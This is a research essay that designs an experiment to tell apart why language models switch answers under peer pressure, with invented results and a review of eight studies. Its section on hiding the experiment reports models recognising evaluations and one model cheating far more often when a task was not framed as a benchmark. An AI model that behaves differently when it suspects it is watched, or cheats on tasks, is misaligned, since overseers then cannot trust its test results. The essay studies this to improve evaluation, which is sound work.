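Researchers have mostly tested the explanations for a model's switch separately, using different models, questions and prompts. A single experiment could compare them by varying how reliable the others are, whether they will see the model's answer, and whether any people are involved. None of the main studies varies all three, though together they have tried most parts of this design.

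### The design

The model first answers a set of two-option questions alone. For each question it got right, the researchers give it a second prompt in which three lines all name the wrong option, and they count how often it switches. In some prompts, the lines come from three people who each tossed a coin. In others, they come from three people who worked separately and are each right 90% of the time on questions of this kind. In a third version, they come from a program that picked one of the two letters at random and printed it three times. The researchers also repeat the question without naming an option, to measure how often the model changes its answer anyway.

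The prompts with people also differ in who will see the model's answer. One sentence in the prompt can change this, as in Bito and colleagues' secret and named ballots.

With only two options, the coin-tossers' answers carry no information about which is correct. Using three people keeps the story believable. Three coins all land on the wrong option one time in eight, but six do so only one time in 64, so a model might reasonably doubt that six people who agreed had really tossed coins. Three people with 90% accuracy are still strong evidence, since they multiply the odds of their answer by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. That is enough to overturn any answer the model holds with less than about 99.9% confidence.

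The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of correct answers that the model gives up.

| Comparison | Others as evidence | Copying | Habit of agreeing with people | Response to an audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text instead of a plain re-ask | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| Coin-flip peers in secret instead of random text | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
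| Coin-flip peers in public instead of in secret | No change | No change | No change | Rises |
| Reliable peers in secret instead of coin-flip peers | Rises | No change | No change | No change |

A habit of agreeing and a response to an audience are both forms of normative conformity, but they need separate columns because a model could have one without the other.

Two more versions of the random text would help interpret the results. In one, the random letter is the right answer. Hu and Qu's models dropped many correct answers even when unattributed lines gave the same answer. If that happens here, some of the effect of random text is confusion rather than copying. In the other version, three people who have given no answer will see the model's reply. If the model then follows the random text more often, being watched affects it even when the observers have given no answer to agree with.

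### An invented example

Suppose the experiment gave the following results. All of these numbers are invented.

| Second prompt | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | 5% |
| Random text | 20% |
| Coin-flip peers, secret | 22% |
| Coin-flip peers, public | 37% |
| Reliable peers, secret | 60% |
| Reliable peers, public | 70% |

The random text raises the rate by 15 percentage points over the plain re-ask. Attributing the lines to people adds 2 points, an audience adds 15, and making the people reliable adds 38. This model mostly treats the others' answers as evidence, but it also copies text and responds to having an audience. It shows almost no tendency to agree with people who are uninformative and will never see its answer. An experiment with only the last prompt would have measured a conformity rate of 70% without separating these effects.

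If the effects simply added up, the model would lose 75% of its correct answers with reliable peers in public. It actually loses 70%, so the audience adds 10 points here instead of 15. One likely reason is that the evidence has already overturned some of the answers that an audience would have overturned. How much each cause contributes therefore depends on which is counted first. Starting from coin-flip peers in secret, evidence adds 38 points and then the audience adds 10, or the audience adds 15 and then evidence adds 33. Both orders total 48 points, and neither is more correct.

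Percentage points are also a poor measure of how strong each influence is. The random text and the audience each add 15 points, but the text's increase from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds of switching by 4.75, while the audience's increase from 22% to 37% multiplies them by only 2.1. Reliability multiplies them by 5.3, so on this scale the random text is almost as powerful as good evidence. Researchers should therefore also report changes in log-odds, which here are 1.56 for the text, 0.12 for the people, 0.73 for the audience and 1.67 for reliability.

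Whether the audience matters less when peers are reliable depends on the measure. In log-odds, it seems to matter less, adding only 0.44 with reliable peers. A third measure, the share of answers kept in secret that the audience overturns, gives the opposite result. Against coin-flip peers, the model kept 78% of its answers in secret, and the audience lowered that by 15 points, or 19%. Against reliable peers, it kept 40%, and the audience lowered that by 10 points, or 25%. Readers can make all three calculations if a paper reports the rate for every condition.

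Where possible, researchers should also record how much each prompt changes the probability of each option. Hu and Qu suggest estimating the probabilities from a model's outputs when its developer doesn't provide them.

### Checks on the comparisons

The comparisons work only if the model interprets the descriptions of the others roughly as the researchers meant them. To check this, researchers should ask the model in a separate call how likely each of the three people is to be right. If it gives 60% for the coin-tossers, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 3.4, which would justify switching whenever the model's confidence in its own answer was below 77%. What looked like a habit of agreeing would then be informational conformity based on a mistaken estimate. The ratings should also be the same in secret and in public. If the model rates people as more accurate when everyone can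 see the results, on the assumption that they answer more carefully, part of the audience effect is informational.

The experiment also needs groups that are right about questions the model got wrong. Hussain and Nielbo draw on the psychologist Richard Willis's 1965 distinction between *independence*, judging each claim on its merits, and *anticonformity*, refusing to change one's answer. Both lead a model to keep its answer when the group is wrong. They differ only when the group is right, because an independent model should accept a correction from reliable peers. Peers who answer by coin flip and happen to be right should correct no more answers than random text does.

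Detecting small effects requires many questions. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between 20% and 22% is about 3.6 points, so the hypothetical 2-point effect could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions in both conditions would narrow the margin somewhat.

Asking more questions doesn't make up for using too few wordings. Hussain and Nielbo graded more than a million responses, but they used one prompt template for each condition and acknowledge that they didn't measure how much a paraphrase would change the results. The format of the question can matter just as much. Hu and Qu's expert panel raised the effect 12.9 points above that of unattributed lines on multiple-choice questions, but only 2.1 points when the models couldn't see the options. The combined test should use perhaps ten versions of each sentence and sometimes give the answers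 in words instead of letters. Its margins of error should reflect the variation between wordings, models and questions.

Some prompts could also award points for correct answers. A model that uses its peers' answers as evidence should then follow the coin-tossers less but still follow the reliable peers.

### Hiding the experiment

A model trained on text about Asch's experiments may recognise three people giving the same wrong answer as a conformity experiment. Current models often consider whether someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was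 being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

A model's guess about what a test measures may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with ordinary use. In these tests, agents carry out long tasks and come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

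A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, reported in peralice's (2026) forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to conflict with this, though peralice calls the results very tentative. The model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". However, that sentence also hints at what the test measures. It barely affected the preceding version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. Disguising a test may therefore be essential for a new model even if it was unnecessary for the previous one.

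If a model recognised the combined test as an experiment, this would probably distort the comparisons between conditions, because it is the sentences about coin-tossing and public ballots that reveal the test's purpose. The model might display independence when the ballot is public, which would hide a normative effect. Or it might act like an Asch participant and conform more, as one model did in Bose's experiment when the prompt named Asch.

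Hu and Qu argue that recognition of the experiment was not the main cause of their results, since wrong answers had similar effects both when they had no speaker and when they appeared in a corrupted log. This makes it less likely that their models were acting out a familiar experiment about peer pressure. But six identical lines asserting an answer also look like some kind of test.

A better disguise would put the same comparisons into routine work. A model could, for example, sort customer complaints into two categories on a form that already shows three reviewers' choices. The form would give each reviewer's past accuracy as 50% or 90% and say whether reviewers can see one another's choices. In the version with random text, a note would say that the form fills empty fields with random entries until someone replaces them. With two categories, a reviewer who is right 50% of the time is as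 uninformative as a coin toss, but much less conspicuous. AISI has taken a similar approach in its alignment tests by building a tool that simulates realistic deployment.

Searching a model's replies for remarks about being tested is a poor way to check the disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can mention tests less often and still tell an evaluation from real use. Even a reliable count of how often a model recognises a test would not show how that recognition changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

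Adapting Hsu and Arnesen's method would be more useful. Researchers could tell some copies of the model that the form tests resistance to group pressure, and others that it tests sorting speed. If the differences between conditions are about the same in both groups, recognition is probably not producing them.

### What the existing studies can establish

The table lists the controls in eight studies that cover most of the methods researchers have tried. "Stated reliability" means the prompt gives the others' accuracy. "Partly" in that column means the prompt instead describes the others or their text in words. "Correct majority" means the study includes cases where following the group is right. A secret ballot counts as a private answer.

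| Study | Plain re-ask | No source | Stated reliability | Audience | Correct majority | Private answer | Recent frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Qu | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hussain and Nielbo | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ravikiran and Vohra | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
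| Bito and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| YS | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Hu and Qu have the best controls for the effect of text, which let them show that most of the switching in their small models doesn't require a named speaker. They recommend that every conformity benchmark report the rates for a plain re-ask, for unattributed lines and for a named source, along with how much the source adds. The combined test would separate the source's added effect into the parts due to evidence, habit and audience. Their data can't do this because their prompts don't include an observer.

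Hussain and Nielbo cover far more models and can show how resisting wrong groups trades off against learning from right ones. They have no re-ask or similar control, so they rely on the finding that models that abandoned their answer switched to the group's answer 84% to 89% of the time. This shows that the models weren't just changing answers at random, but copying would also produce this result.

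The two studies that state the advisers' accuracy have complementary weaknesses. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* used several advisers but varied the scenario along with their accuracy, so it can't show that departures from Bayes' rule are social. Ravikiran and Vohra varied only the accuracy but used a single source, so their study can't show how models combine several people's answers.

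Bito and colleagues show that some models vote differently when others will see the vote. They also compared informed and uninformed peers under both public and secret ballots, which is the closest anyone has come to crossing reliability with audience, but they don't discuss whether the audience mattered less when the peers were better informed. Because the vote has no right answer, the study also can't show whether an audience would make a model answer incorrectly.

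Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compare public and private answers more cleanly, but with only one influential counterpart rather than a group. YS used a whole group and can show that agents' public statements departed from the views the prompt had given them, but not what the agents would have said privately after the discussion.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou show that the newest models in the table follow a group toward plausible words but not absurd ones. Both informational and normative conformity would produce this pattern. They also repeated questions without a group, which serves as a partial re-ask because it shows how much the answers vary by chance.

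None of the eight studies combines a no-source condition with a change of audience, so we do not know whether the audience effects that Bito and colleagues found are larger or smaller than the effect of printing the same answer without attributing it to anyone.

### Limits of the combined test

A model may ignore the stated reliability and assume, for example, that anyone who answers is right 70% of the time. Three such people giving the same answer would multiply its odds by about 12.7 in every condition, so the model would follow coin-tossers and reliable peers equally often. The result would look like a habit of agreeing, with no use of evidence, even though the model was treating every answer as evidence. Asking the model to rate the others would help, but it could repeat the stated 50% and still not use it when answering. The test could also show the others' answers to ten earlier questions,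 with the right answers marked, since a model might use a visible record even if it ignores a percentage.

The causes may also interact so strongly that dividing the switches between them makes little sense. For example, a model might respond to an audience's approval only when the people watching are reliable. Nobody could then say how much of the effect was informational and how much normative. Turner's account of human conformity raises much the same difficulty, because it holds that group membership affects whose judgment seems trustworthy.

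The two kinds of conformity may not correspond to separate processes inside the model. A model could combine everything in the prompt, including the others' accuracy, the audience and the number of times an answer appears, into a single estimate of which reply fits best. The combined test would still find separate effects, because changing any of these would change that estimate. Those effects would help a developer write prompts, but they would not show that training the model to be less sensitive to an audience would leave its use of evidence intact.
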